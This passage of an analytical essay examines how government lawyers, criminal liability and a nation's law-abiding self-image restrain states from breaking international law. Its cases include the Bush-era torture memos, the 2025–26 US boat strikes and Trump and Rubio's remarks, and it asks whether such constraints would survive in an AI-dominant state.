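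The plan then goes to the Pentagon's lawyers and, if it is important enough, to a group of lawyers from several departments that meets under the National Security Council. The Legal Adviser will ask what entitles the United States to use force in that country. Either the host government's consent or a valid claim of self-defence would be enough. If the plan relies on consent that nobody has requested, the Legal Adviser's objection delays it, and the host may refuse.

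OLC considers whether the president can order the strike without Congress. If it says no, the operation ordinarily stops, but the president can look for a different answer. In 2011 American aircraft were attacking Libyan government forces, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 allowed only sixty days of "hostilities" without Congress's approval. The acting head of OLC and the Pentagon's general counsel both thought the limit applied. President Obama preferred the advice of two other lawyers, who thought the campaign fell short of hostilities, partly because it put American forces in little danger. One of the two was Koh, then the State Department's Legal Adviser.

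If the president approves the warehouse strike, the Pentagon issues an execute order with rules of engagement. A judge advocate in the operations centre may still advise the commander to hold fire, for instance when a busload of workers arrives, but the commander decides. Lawyers make none of the decisions in this process, so a legal objection has force only if the decision-maker fears the consequences of ignoring it.

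Criminal law is the most direct reason for that fear. The military code punishes murder, the War Crimes Act of 1996 makes serious breaches of the laws of war a federal crime, and another statute punishes torture abroad. An officer who ignored written legal advice would struggle to plead good faith later. Officers also risk their careers, because the Senate has to approve senior promotions and can hold one up over a scandal. Lawyers who sign something indefensible can lose their licences, which the states grant rather than the federal government. Courts rarely review military strikes, but they hear cases about prisoners and secret documents.

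The fear of prosecution also makes OLC useful to a government that wants to go ahead. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute someone for relying on its own advice, so some officials have called a favourable opinion a "golden shield". Executive Functions' *In the Media* records that Goldsmith, who ran OLC in 2003 and 2004, applied the phrase to the boat strikes. A favourable opinion becomes more useful to a government's leaders as its employees take legal review more seriously.

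### How the torture ban came undone

American officials had sometimes broken the ban on torture before 2001. *How Norms Die* (2014), a response to the philosopher Christopher Kutz in Ethics & International Affairs, summarizes his argument that they did so furtively, and that policymakers generally considered torture out of the question and did not weigh it against other options. In Hopf's terms, the ban was a habit. A guest in a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment makes a similar point about international law more broadly, saying it worked so well because people took its basic principles for granted. The interviewer, Jon Bateman, replied that this was perilous, since a new leader could simply start thinking differently.

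On 1 August 2002 OLC sent the White House counsel a memorandum signed by its head, Jay Bybee, and largely drafted by his deputy, John Yoo. American law defined torture as an act intended to cause severe pain or suffering. Bybee and Yoo read "severe" physical pain as the kind that accompanies organ failure, the loss of a bodily function or even death. They also argued that the statute could not bind interrogations the president ordered as commander in chief. In a second memorandum of the same date, OLC relied on facts supplied by the CIA to approve ten interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, for use on one CIA prisoner.

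*The lawyers' war*, a study of the episode, describes how officials built an explicit legal framework for such practices. It quotes the historian Alfred McCoy, who saw a change from the CIA's highly secretive Cold War torture to "open, even defiant" coercion. It also quotes Goldsmith's opposite complaint, that law had strangled the Bush administration and that the war had been "lawyered to death". Both descriptions can be true, because officials who were not worried about the law would have had no reason to ask for such elaborate opinions.

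McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, explains how a strong norm against torture could weaken in the country that had done most to promote it. Earlier theories of how norms develop usually ended at internalization, as though a state that had absorbed a rule would keep it. McKeown adds a stage in which the rule decays. Senior members of the Bush administration acted as "norm revisionists", presenting torture as a necessary tool in the war on terror and reinterpreting the country's obligations to match. Many Americans then came to accept torture. McKeown concludes that moral norms people take for granted "may prove shallow and fleeting" unless somebody defends them.

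The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in Duck of Minerva's *Death to Norms* (2012), liked the idea of treating the Bush administration as a campaigner against a norm, with tactics much like those of the movement to ban landmines. McKeown thinks that openly claiming a rule no longer applies does more harm than breaking it and denying the breach, but Carpenter did not think McKeown had shown this. She also objected that McKeown relied too much on the apathy of the American public, when the reaction of other states was the better test of an international norm. But the domestic reaction matters more for a state that others cannot punish, so McKeown was right to focus on it.

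### The dissenters and the reversal

The ban on torture weakened more in some parts of the government than in others. When the commander at Guantánamo Bay asked in October 2002 for permission to use harsher interrogation methods, lawyers for all four armed services raised concerns in writing. The legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff began a fuller review, but the chairman told her to stop, at the request of the Pentagon's general counsel, William Haynes. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved most of the methods on 2 December.

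Later that month the Navy's criminal investigators told its general counsel, Alberto Mora, what was happening to prisoners. Mora took his objections to Haynes, without success. On 15 January 2003 he gave Haynes a draft memorandum that called the methods cruel and unusual treatment at best and torture at worst, and warned that he would sign it that afternoon. Rumsfeld suspended his approval the same day. Mora had no power to stop the methods himself, but a signed memorandum would leave a record that prosecutors, judges or Congress could find.

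Rumsfeld then set up a working group on interrogation, and OLC gave it an opinion much like the August memorandum. The services' top uniformed lawyers protested. Jack Rives of the Air Force warned that some of the methods broke the military code and exposed interrogators to prosecution. He also feared the methods would lower the standard of treatment for captured Americans. The Pentagon completed the group's report in April without telling the dissenters, and Mora believed the project had lapsed.

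Goldsmith took over OLC that October and thought the opinions were badly reasoned. In December 2003 he told the Pentagon to stop relying on the opinion written for the working group. Photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, became public in April 2004, and the August memorandum leaked in June. Goldsmith then withdrew it and resigned.

His withdrawal of the memorandum did not end the practice. In its replacement, issued in December 2004, OLC called torture abhorrent but added in a footnote that its earlier conclusions about the treatment of prisoners would not change. In May 2005 OLC secretly approved the CIA's techniques again.

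Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act that December. It banned cruel treatment and limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual, but it did not apply that limit to the CIA. It also gave interrogators a defence if they could not reasonably have known that their conduct was unlawful, and it named good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice as an important factor. The Act thus restored part of the ban while protecting people who had followed OLC's opinions.

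In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which forbids cruel and humiliating treatment, applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. The ruling made prosecution a more serious risk because the War Crimes Act punished any breach of that article. Four months later Congress narrowed the act and backdated the change, and in 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel approved a shorter list of CIA interrogation techniques.

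President Obama ended the programme by executive order on 22 January 2009, two days after taking office. He required every agency to follow the field manual and told officials not to rely on the Justice Department's interrogation advice from the Bush years. Congress wrote the field-manual rule into a statute in 2015 so that a later president could not cancel it by order alone.

Restoring the ban required a leak, a new head of OLC, Congress, the Supreme Court and an election, and foreign governments also helped. According to a University of Southern Denmark paper on the CIA's secret prisons, several host states ordered the prisons shut after *The Washington Post* revealed them in 2005. The CIA struggled to find replacements and expected foreign intelligence services to become less cooperative. This history therefore does not show that domestic institutions could have restored the ban alone.

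The professional consequences for the lawyers were mild. The Justice Department's ethics office found that Bybee and Yoo had committed misconduct, but a senior official overruled it in 2010. By then Bybee was a federal appeals judge, whom the Senate had confirmed in March 2003, before it knew the memorandum existed. Nobody faced charges for using the methods OLC had approved.

### The military lawyers and the boats

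The armed services' lawyers had put up the main resistance to torture inside the Pentagon. In 2004 Congress recognized their value by forbidding Defense Department officials to interfere with the Judge Advocates General's independent legal advice, though the law did not guarantee that those who gave it would keep their jobs.

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and asked for nominations for new Judge Advocates General in all three departments. He said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks to the commander in chief's orders. After the dismissals, any judge advocate thinking of raising an objection could see that it might end their career. Still, an elected government is entitled to choose its senior officers, and some commanders had complained for years that lawyers made them too cautious.

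The campaign against suspected drug boats began that summer. *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over documents, gives the dates. On 25 July President Trump authorized military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organizations. On 5 August Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected smuggling vessels, reportedly without requiring forces to identify anyone on board. The first strike came on 2 September, three days before OLC issued its legal opinion.

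Lawyers had objected before the first strike. The Intercept (2025) reported that senior military and civilian lawyers were increasingly questioning the proposed strikes. NBC News reported that the senior judge advocate at Southern Command, which is responsible for Latin America, had disagreed with the administration's position in August, and that more senior officials overruled him. According to The Intercept's sources, OLC's opinion was meant to protect everyone in the chain of command from prosecution. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes* reports that Hegseth defended the strikes by saying the government had "lawyers on lawyers" and all the authority it needed.

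On the first day, American forces hit a disabled boat a second time and killed two survivors. Goldsmith wrote that, if the press account was correct, this appeared to be murder. The Pentagon's law of war manual uses firing on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* concludes that the strike on the survivors would have been unlawful even in a real war with the cartels. The administration and some Republican lawmakers defended the second strike. However, PBS News' *U.S. military strikes three more alleged drug boats, killing 3 and possibly* reports that by the end of 2025 Southern Command said it had called the Coast Guard as soon as people jumped from boats under attack. Scrutiny at home may have changed how the military treated survivors, but it did not stop the strikes.

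Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026) report in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* that the campaign had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels by 1 December 2026. Ceder (2026) reports in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* that a strike on 30 November killed six people.

Foreign governments had less influence over the boat strikes than over the secret prisons. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats because it did not want to be complicit, but the strikes continued. The CIA needed other countries' territory for its prisons, whereas the Navy could find and sink small boats largely on its own. An AI-dominant state would probably need foreign help for even fewer of its operations.

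### The administration's legal case

The administration's argument begins with self-defence. The ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes* quotes its description of the cartels as "non-state armed groups" whose actions amount to an armed attack on the United States. If that description is right, the country is in an armed conflict, and the law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy targets without first trying to arrest anybody. The White House calls the smugglers "unlawful combatants". Al Jazeera's *Trump administration backs legal immunity for strikes in Caribbean* (2025) credits the term to the Bush administration, but the Supreme Court had used it in 1942.

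OLC's opinion reportedly also treats the drugs as the target. The Intercept's sources described a theory that the cargo is a lawful military objective because it earns money for the cartels' war. The theory has some precedent in American practice. The United States has long held that it may attack property that sustains an enemy's war effort, a view many other countries reject. In 2015 and 2016 it bombed the Islamic State's oil trucks and stores of cash.

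Administration officials also told Congress that the sixty-day limit on hostilities does not apply, since the boats' crews cannot endanger American forces. Koh made a similar argument over Libya. The argument grows stronger as a state's own soldiers face less risk, so a state that fought mainly with machines might almost never be engaged in "hostilities". Legal habit worked against restraint here, because one government's narrow reading became a precedent for the next.

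Critics dispute the first step because an armed conflict with a non-state group requires sustained fighting against an organized armed force, and they deny that drug smuggling meets this test. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law permits killing only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. Just Security finds no legal basis for attacking the drugs, the boats or the people on board under human rights law or the law of armed conflict.

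The critics have the stronger argument. The Islamic State precedent helps only if there is already a war, and there plainly was one against the Islamic State. Even in a war, the right to destroy a cargo would not make its carriers legitimate targets. OLC suggested otherwise in a separate opinion on the capture of Venezuela's president, which described "assisting in war-sustaining activities" as a way civilians directly participate in hostilities and so lose their protection from attack. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* calls this deeply troubling and denies that such help counts as direct participation. Under OLC's definition, a farmer who sold food to an army might be a target.

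Just Security also found that the Venezuela opinion relied heavily on the president's determinations of fact and law. In 2002, OLC similarly relied on the CIA's account of the facts. A lawyer who accepts the client's account can apply the law carefully to the wrong facts, and outsiders cannot correct those facts while the opinion is secret.

### Brakes or suppliers of permission?

On one reading of this history, government lawyers restrain the state. Mora stopped the Pentagon's harshest methods for a time with an unsigned draft, and Goldsmith withdrew opinions that his own side wanted to keep. The published record may also understate lawyers' influence, because operations that they quietly talk commanders out of seldom make the news, and historians mostly learn about the disputes that lawyers lost.

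On the other reading, lawyers mainly give the state permission to act. Samuel Moyn, a professor of law and history at Yale, is the best-known sceptic. In his 2021 book *Humane*, he argued that lawyers who made America's wars less brutal also made them easier to continue. In Review of Democracy's *Can Courts Save Democracy?* (2025), he draws on the philosopher Judith Shklar to criticize lawyers for imagining that law operates independently of politics. His interview about the second Trump presidency, given just before the November 2026 midterm elections, has a headline that sums up his view, *Trump has succeeded through the law* (Barzegar 2026).

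The boat strikes partly support Moyn. The administration sought a legal opinion even though the president denied that international law was relevant. The military had its own reason to want one, because American criminal law still applied to those carrying out the strikes. The government still had the habit of asking a lawyer, but it obtained a favourable answer. Without this habit, commanders would have had less use for the opinion.

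But the first strike came before OLC had issued its opinion, so the leadership was willing to begin without a finished document, though OLC may have given advice orally. The opinion probably mattered more in the following months, when many more officers had to plan and carry out strikes.

The two readings are compatible, because the same office can restrain one president and assist the next. A lawyer restrains leaders when they cannot easily get a different answer from someone else and ignoring the advice is risky. In January 2003, Mora's signature would have created a record that Haynes could not erase. In August 2025, the government overruled its command lawyer, and OLC's answer then removed most of the risk of doing so.

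### Which supports a government can remove

Secrecy weakens almost every check on a legal opinion. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued to obtain the boat-strike opinion, and on 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected several of the government's reasons for withholding it. He found that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy", according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). But he held that the privilege for presidential communications might protect the whole document, unless the government had circulated it too widely.

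The government then refused to tell him who had seen it, arguing that sharing a document within the executive branch could never end the privilege. On 27 October he called its arguments "baseless". The government wanted the opinion to reassure everyone who took part in the strikes, but it also needed to show that hardly anyone outside the president's circle had read it. More than a year after the first strike, the public still could not read the legal case for it.

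Government lawyers who give permission can be rewarded with promotion. Trump nominated T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, to be a federal judge in Texas. Fidell and Lepper (2026), in *On the Gaiser Nomination*, published a statement from experts in military law who opposed the choice because of Gaiser's advice on the boat strikes and the war with Iran. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, blocked the nomination in November 2026, and Trump withdrew it. Cornyn's stated objections, however, were that Gaiser was not from Texas and had little trial experience (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama Signed Off on Deadly*). Bybee had become a judge because his opinion was secret. The public knew about Gaiser's opinion, but that was apparently not why his nomination failed.

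The table sorts the supports of legalism by whether they depend on other states.

| Support | Needs strong foreign states? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | No | OLC approves the act, the president pardons it, or Congress narrows the statute |
| Independent military lawyers | No | The government dismisses them or asks someone else |
| Promotion | No | The government nominates lawyers who gave it the answer it wanted |
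| Licence to practise law | No | Few people can complain about an opinion they cannot read |
| Courts | No | The government claims secrecy, or the victims cannot sue |
| Congress | No | Leaders withhold information, or their party protects them |
| Foreign help with an operation | Yes | The state no longer needs it |
| Fear for captured soldiers | Yes | No enemy can capture any |

Most of the supports are domestic, so an AI-dominant state would start with them in place. But a government can remove several of them on its own. It can dismiss a general or choose a more agreeable lawyer in a day, and it can classify a legal opinion as soon as it is written. The US president can pardon federal crimes, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts.

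The president cannot dismiss judges with life tenure, an elected Congress or the state bars, so they are harder to remove. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 (PBS News, *Trump withdraws judge nomination after outgoing Texas Republican Sen. John Cornyn objected*, 2026) and will then be able to demand documents and hold hearings on the strikes. A later Justice Department could also disagree with OLC's opinion, although experience after 2009 suggests that it would not prosecute people who had relied on it.

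These independent bodies mostly act after the event. Nearly six and a half years passed between the August 2002 memorandum and Obama's order, which did nothing for prisoners whom interrogators had already tortured. In an AI-dominant state, domestic institutions could plausibly end an unlawful policy that lasted for years, but they would be much less use against a single, irreversible operation that was over in days. The outcome in that case would depend on the lawyers who see the plan beforehand, and they are the ones a government can most easily replace.

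## The self-image of a law-abiding state

Many states describe themselves as law-abiding in schoolbooks, speeches and officials' oaths. This *legal identity* is one of the internal deterrents to breaking international law. A president can replace a general counsel in a day, but changing how people see their country takes much longer. Legal identity can also affect decisions that no lawyer reviews, because leaders who are proud of their country's respect for law may never ask for an unlawful plan.

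A state's self-image doesn't depend on foreign enforcement, so in principle it could outlast any shift in power. But people can go on believing their country obeys the law when it doesn't.

### How a breach can hurt without a punishment

International relations scholars have usually assumed that states want physical security. Jennifer Mitzen argued in 2006 that states also want *ontological security*, a stable sense of who they are. The phrase comes from the psychiatrist R. D. Laing, and the sociologist Anthony Giddens later used it to explain why people depend on daily routine, which spares them constant anxiety about who they are and what to expect. Mitzen argued that leaders get used to treating another country as an ally or an enemy, and come to define their own country by that relationship. They may then keep up a conflict that harms both sides because they would not know what their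 country stood for without it.

Brent Steele's 2008 book on ontological security focuses more on the story that leaders tell about their country's past than on relationships. Acting against that story causes shame, and leaders may accept large material losses to avoid that shame. One of Steele's cases is Belgium in 1914. An 1839 treaty required Belgium to stay neutral towards all the great powers, which in turn guaranteed its neutrality. On 2 August 1914 Germany demanded passage for an army heading to France. It promised to leave after the war and pay for any damage, threatened to treat Belgium as an enemy if it resisted, and allowed twelve hours for an answer. The Belgian government replied that giving way would sacrifice the nation's honour. German troops invaded on 4 August and occupied almost the whole country for four years.

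Belgium had other reasons to refuse. Letting the German army through would have made Belgium an accomplice against France and made its independence depend on German goodwill, while resistance could bring British and French help. But the government could have protested and stood aside, as Luxembourg did. Belgium's leaders behaved as if breaking the country's obligations would do more harm to its self-image than they could accept, even if the alternative was fighting a much stronger army, so self-image can be a very strong reason to obey. Still, a foreign ultimatum tends to unite people around their principles. An AI-dominant state would be responding to an opportunity rather than an insult, and it could give up its principles gradually.

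In Mitzen's version of the theory, a state's identity rests on its relationships, so dominance would upset it. A country whose leaders saw it as first among allies would suddenly have no equals. In Steele's version, identity rests on a national story and could last as long as people kept telling that story. Neither version requires the identity to be a law-abiding one. Leaders who think of their country as a conqueror may be ashamed of restraint, so the need for a stable identity can also lead a state to break the law.

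### Leaders, officials and legislators

Like social pressure, a self-image can restrain a state only through particular people. Recordings and memoirs of the Cuban missile crisis show how it influenced leaders. In October 1962 President Kennedy's advisers discussed a surprise air attack on Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, objected that this would be a Pearl Harbor in reverse and contrary to American traditions. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison was foolish. But Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, who had favoured an air strike, later recalled that Robert Kennedy had persuaded him to change his mind.

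The president chose a naval blockade. He also feared a Soviet move against Berlin, so the case does not isolate the effect of self-image. It does suggest that a self-image is likely to forbid acts that resemble a famous crime against the country. The advisers recoiled from such an act but were much less troubled by the blockade, although its legality was also doubtful. An AI-enabled operation might resemble nothing in the national memory, and then nobody would feel that the country was acting against its own character.

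In September 2020 a British minister, Brandon Lewis, told the House of Commons that a bill on trade with Northern Ireland would break international law "in a very specific and limited way". Jonathan Jones, the head of the government's legal service, resigned the same day, and one of the government's law officers resigned a week later. The House of Lords voted to remove the offending clauses, and the government dropped them in December. Britain also faced external pressure, because the European Union had threatened legal action and a trade deal was at stake. But the two who resigned could not reconcile the bill with their idea of their own job. They might have stayed if the government had offered a plausible legal argument instead of admitting the breach.

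In 2017 the political scientist Burcu Bayram surveyed German parliamentarians to explain why some were more willing than others to comply with European Union law. The strength of a politician's European identity and the cost of compliance both predicted support for complying, and identity changed how much the cost mattered. In related work that year, Bayram linked politicians' sense of obligation towards international law to a cosmopolitan identity, meaning that they identified with people beyond their nation.

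Bayram's results support the view that identity, as well as interests, affects attitudes to law. However, that identity is membership of a wider community, not pride in one's own country for keeping its promises. German politicians have met their counterparts constantly in European institutions for decades, and a dominant state could end such contact. The politicians were also answering a survey, which is easier than voting for a burdensome law.

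### Do citizens care whether an act is legal?

Many researchers have tested citizens' views with survey experiments. They describe a policy to everyone, tell a random part of the sample that the policy breaks international law, and compare the two groups' answers. Because of the random assignment, a difference between the groups shows the effect of the message.

In a 2013 experiment, Geoffrey Wallace varied how binding an international agreement against torture was, how precise its rules were, and how far it left enforcement to outsiders. How binding it was made little difference to Americans' attitudes. Precision and outside enforcement mattered much more, and reactions varied with political ideology. This is discouraging for the idea of a law-abiding self-image, because people who wanted their country to keep its commitments should have cared most about whether the agreement was binding.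 An AI-dominant state would also escape outside enforcement, one of the two features that mattered more.

Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg ran a similar test in 2016. A bare majority of Americans who received no legal message supported torture. Telling others that torture violated international law, or even the US Constitution, did not reduce support by a statistically significant amount.

The effect was clearer for refugee policy. In *Rulers or Rules?*, Strezhnev, Simmons and Kim (2019) asked people in the United States, Australia and India about restrictions on refugees that probably broke international law. They randomly varied whether respondents read that the policy was illegal, that national leaders supported it, or both. The legal message lowered support by at most 10 percentage points, and the leaders' endorsement did not significantly weaken that effect. Strezhnev and colleagues conclude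 that international law can sway some voters even on a highly politicized issue and against their own government.

A 10-point swing could defeat a policy that divided the public evenly, but would hardly affect a popular one. The swing may also be smaller in other countries. *Public Preferences for International Law* calls the experimental evidence mixed, with American studies generally finding that voters dislike breaches. In Turkey, Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree found that reminding people of their country's duties under refugee law made them less willing to accept refugees, which was a nationalist backlash. A legal argument may sound like foreign interference in countries whose national story is about resisting it.

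Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested a far more extreme case in 2017. They asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran that had begun with an Iranian attack on an American warship. The United States could continue a ground invasion, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. About 56% preferred the bomb. When the expected number of Iranian deaths rose to two million, about 48% still preferred it. In both versions, nearly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike.

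Deliberately bombing a city's civilians is among the clearest violations of the laws of war, so these answers show that a legal identity may count for little once American lives are at stake. But Sagan and Valentino did not tell respondents what the law was. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the study in 2020 and found stronger support for protecting civilians, particularly when the survey prompted people to think about the laws of war.

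The experiment also depends on respondents having to choose between foreign civilians and their own soldiers. Dominance might remove that trade-off, because a state that fought with machines would seldom face it. Its citizens would then have less reason to excuse an atrocity, but also less reason to pay attention to the war.

### Three ways to keep the self-image and drop the constraint

People who value their country's respect for law can still accept a breach if they do not see it as one. Suppose officials would regard a definite breach as a loss of 4 units to their image of their country, and they are 90% sure that a proposed act would be a breach. The expected internal loss is 3.6, which outweighs the gain of 2 in the repeated game described earlier. If a legal opinion lowers their certainty to 30%, the expected loss falls to 1.2 and they go ahead. The numbers are invented, but the example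 shows how a state can lose a constraint even though its people value the law as much as before.

*Reinterpretation* works this way. The American torture opinions of 2002, for example, let officials keep saying that the country did not torture. Governments also defend their conduct to the public. *Strategies of Contestation* notes that they rarely accept an accusation of breach passively, and cites research in which their framing changed public opinion. In the refugee experiments, for example, the president's endorsement made the restrictive policy seem more lawful to Republicans in the United States, but did not make it more popular among them. Those voters could then support the policy and still think of their country as following the rules.

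A government can also claim to be an *exception*, accepting that a rule is good and should bind others but not itself. Writing about American exceptionalism in 2005, the historian Michael Ignatieff described how the United States promotes human rights treaties while exempting Americans from them, often by adding reservations or not ratifying. Many Americans see no contradiction in this, because they think their country upholds the system and may need more freedom than the states it protects. Koh has described a milder version, in which the United States supports a legal regime from outside, like a flying buttress against a cathedral. For instance, it follows most of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea without having joined it.

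Chatham House replies that if one powerful state exempts itself, others will claim the same right and the system will not survive. This is a good reason for an ordinary great power to hold back. An AI-dominant state would care less, because the states that copied it could hurt one another but not it. Its leaders would also more easily believe that ordinary rules had not been written for them, because their country really could do things that no other country could.

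*Lawful exit* goes further than an exception because it ends the obligation. Most treaties allow a party to leave after giving notice. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, so leaving is a regular, if uncommon, part of treaty practice. Exit clauses also encourage states to join treaties whose effects they cannot foresee. A state that leaves under such a clause keeps its promise in the narrow sense, since the promise included the right to leave.

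The second Trump administration has been withdrawing from international agreements and organizations on an unusual scale. It began with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization (WHO) on its first day in office, and in January 2026 it announced its departure from 66 organizations.

| Commitment | American announcement | When the exit takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
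| WHO | January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency | July 2025 | 31 December 2026 |
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | January 2026 | One year after formal notice |

The government followed the exit procedures only in part. Under the order on the Paris Agreement, the United States would consider its obligations over as soon as it gave notice, although the agreement sets a one-year delay. When Congress approved WHO membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current year. The United States gave notice but left about $260 million unpaid. The January 2026 list also included the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, whose members are individual jurists rather than states.

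Even so, an administration with little regard for international law sent its notices and mostly waited out the year. State Department officials knew the procedure, and following it had almost no downside. This is some evidence that legal routine can continue under leaders who do not share the identity behind it. As with the ABM Treaty, it is weak evidence about restraint, because a government that has decided to ignore a climate treaty loses little by remaining a member for another year.

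Some commitments expire, so a state can lose a constraint without breaking them or filing a notice. In January 2026 Trump was asked about the last major nuclear arms treaty with Russia, which had four weeks left to run. He said "If it expires, it expires" and promised a better agreement, The Irish Times reported in *‘I don’t need international law’* (2026).

Leaving a treaty does not release a state from customary law, as the Vienna Convention confirms, and the UN Charter has no exit clause. A dominant state could lawfully leave agreements on climate, health or missiles, and probably most future agreements on AI, but not the ban on conquest. To invade a neighbour and still see itself as law-abiding, it would have to reinterpret the ban or claim an exception.

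### When leaders reject the identity openly

Using any of the three methods shows some respect for the law, since a government needs them only if it wants to see itself as lawful. In 2026 two of the most powerful people in the American government spoke as if they no longer cared about this.

On 7 January, hours after the withdrawal from the 66 organizations, journalists from *The New York Times* asked President Trump whether anything limited his power in the world. He replied that his own morality and mind were "the only thing that can stop me". He added "and that's very good", according to the released transcript quoted in IANS's *Trump says only his ‘morality’ limits his power*. When asked about international law, he said "I don't need international law" and that he was not looking to hurt people.

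Headlines generally stopped there, but when the journalists pressed Trump on whether his administration had to obey international law, he answered "I do", then said it depended on how one defined international law. Chatham House interprets the interview as Trump accepting that the law exists but claiming the right to decide when the United States should comply. This reading fits his full remarks better than the view that he rejected international law altogether.

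Trump was in effect describing an internal restraint on breaking international law, his own conscience, that does not depend on foreign states. But a president's private morality is a poor substitute for a country's identity as a law-abiding state. Officials can hold a law-abiding country to a text that everyone can read, whereas no one else can check what the president's conscience requires, and it stops restraining the state when he leaves office.

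Trump also explained in the interview why the United States should own Greenland, a territory of its ally Denmark. A 1951 treaty already allowed the United States to reopen bases there, but he wanted ownership because he felt it was "psychologically needed for success". This is a very clear example of the motive that theorists of ontological security describe, but here the self-image was a reason to take territory.

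Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke about the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 13 November to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. If the court tried to enforce its "paper decrees" on Americans, he said, the answer would probably be that of the Roman general Pompey: "Stop quoting laws to men with swords." Israel National News' *Rubio warns ICC* (2026) quotes the passage at length. According to The Straits Times' *Rubio assails international court in speech to conservative legal group* (2026), the administration had already announced sanctions meant to stifle the court, and these will take effect in April unless the court's supporters reach an agreement with Washington.

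The remark is less novel than it sounds. The United States never ratified the court's treaty, and governments of both parties have denied that the court can try Americans without U.S. consent. Congress passed a law in 2002 that lets the president use "all means necessary" to free Americans whom the court detains. In the same speech, Rubio complained of laws "we neither consent nor control". His objection about consent is a legal argument, and serious lawyers disagree about it.

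Rubio's objections went beyond the court. In the State Department's text, *Secretary Rubio Delivers Remarks at the National Lawyers Convention* (2026), he objects that critics have invoked international law against nearly every major foreign policy decision of the administration, including the boat strikes and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The argument from consent fails in these cases, because the United States helped write the UN Charter and ratified it. The story about Pompey does not help Rubio either, because Pompey was refusing to honour his own state's law. In Plutarch's version, the people of Messana in Sicily told Pompey that an old Roman law put them outside his jurisdiction.

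Another part of the speech may matter more in the long run. Rubio praised the Federalist Society for understanding that elections alone do not change a country. He argued that lasting power comes from shaping the values and assumptions with which lawyers and judges think, which takes a generation or more, and he applied this lesson to international law. His argument resembles Koh's account of internalization, except that Rubio wants to reverse the result. If he is right about the timescale, American legal identity will not disappear under one administration, but a determined movement could replace it with another. Rubio's *Statement before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (2026) had already described the purpose of foreign policy as defending the nation's people, homeland, sovereignty, civilization and future, a list that does not include law.

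### The Americans who still claim it

Rubio's critics largely appealed to national identity. David Crane, a former American security official who became the first chief prosecutor of the UN-backed war crimes court for Sierra Leone, wrote in Jurist that the remark put the country "on the wrong side of its own history". Crane recalled that Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, had insisted that the rules applied to Germany's leaders must bind the victors too.

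Duffy (2026), a retired navy captain, made a similar case in *Marco Rubio is No Statesman*. He quoted President George H. W. Bush's hope in 1990 for a world where "the strong respect the rights of the weak", and said this principle had once guided Republican foreign policy. Tannehill (2026), in *Rubio’s and Hegseth’s “Swords” Comments Should Sicken Sane People*, accused Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of not knowing what the United States is supposed to mean. Others had made the argument before the speech. Corrarino (2026), in *As American as International Law*, used a Fourth of July barbecue to show how international rules shape ordinary American life. Scharf (2026), in *Standing Up for International Law*, urged international associations to defend the law against the American government's attacks.

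These writers have a strong historical case. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that his country would not recognize territory taken by force, and the idea later became a general rule. But a country can honour the law's founders and still dislike being bound by it. Sharma (2026), in *A-Pathy in the USA*, argues that American indifference to international law is not an aberration, because historians of the subject have long admired Rome and treated its unconstrained power as part of the law's heritage. Sharma is writing about how scholars tell history, not about how states behave, but the argument helps explain why Rubio could quote a Roman general to a room full of lawyers.

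The older identity has had little visible effect on policy so far. Duffy cites a press report that officials in Rubio's department questioned the legality of the boat strikes, but the strikes continued. The day after Trump's January interview, the Senate agreed to debate a resolution limiting military action in Venezuela. Senator Rand Paul thought the president's talk of staying there for years might have tipped the vote, which suggests that some senators worried more about a long commitment than a breach of law. A week later the Senate killed the resolution by one vote. When a vote is that close, even a modest attachment to legality can decide it, though it cannot stop a popular policy.

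Rubio's critics can also point out that, as a senator, he demanded that China obey a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal against its claims in the South China Sea. Duffy notes that he repeated the demand as secretary of state in 2025. Leaders who still need the law against a rival have a reason to keep using legal language. An AI-dominant state would have much less reason to, because it could push its rivals back without relying on the law.

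### China's self-image and the Party

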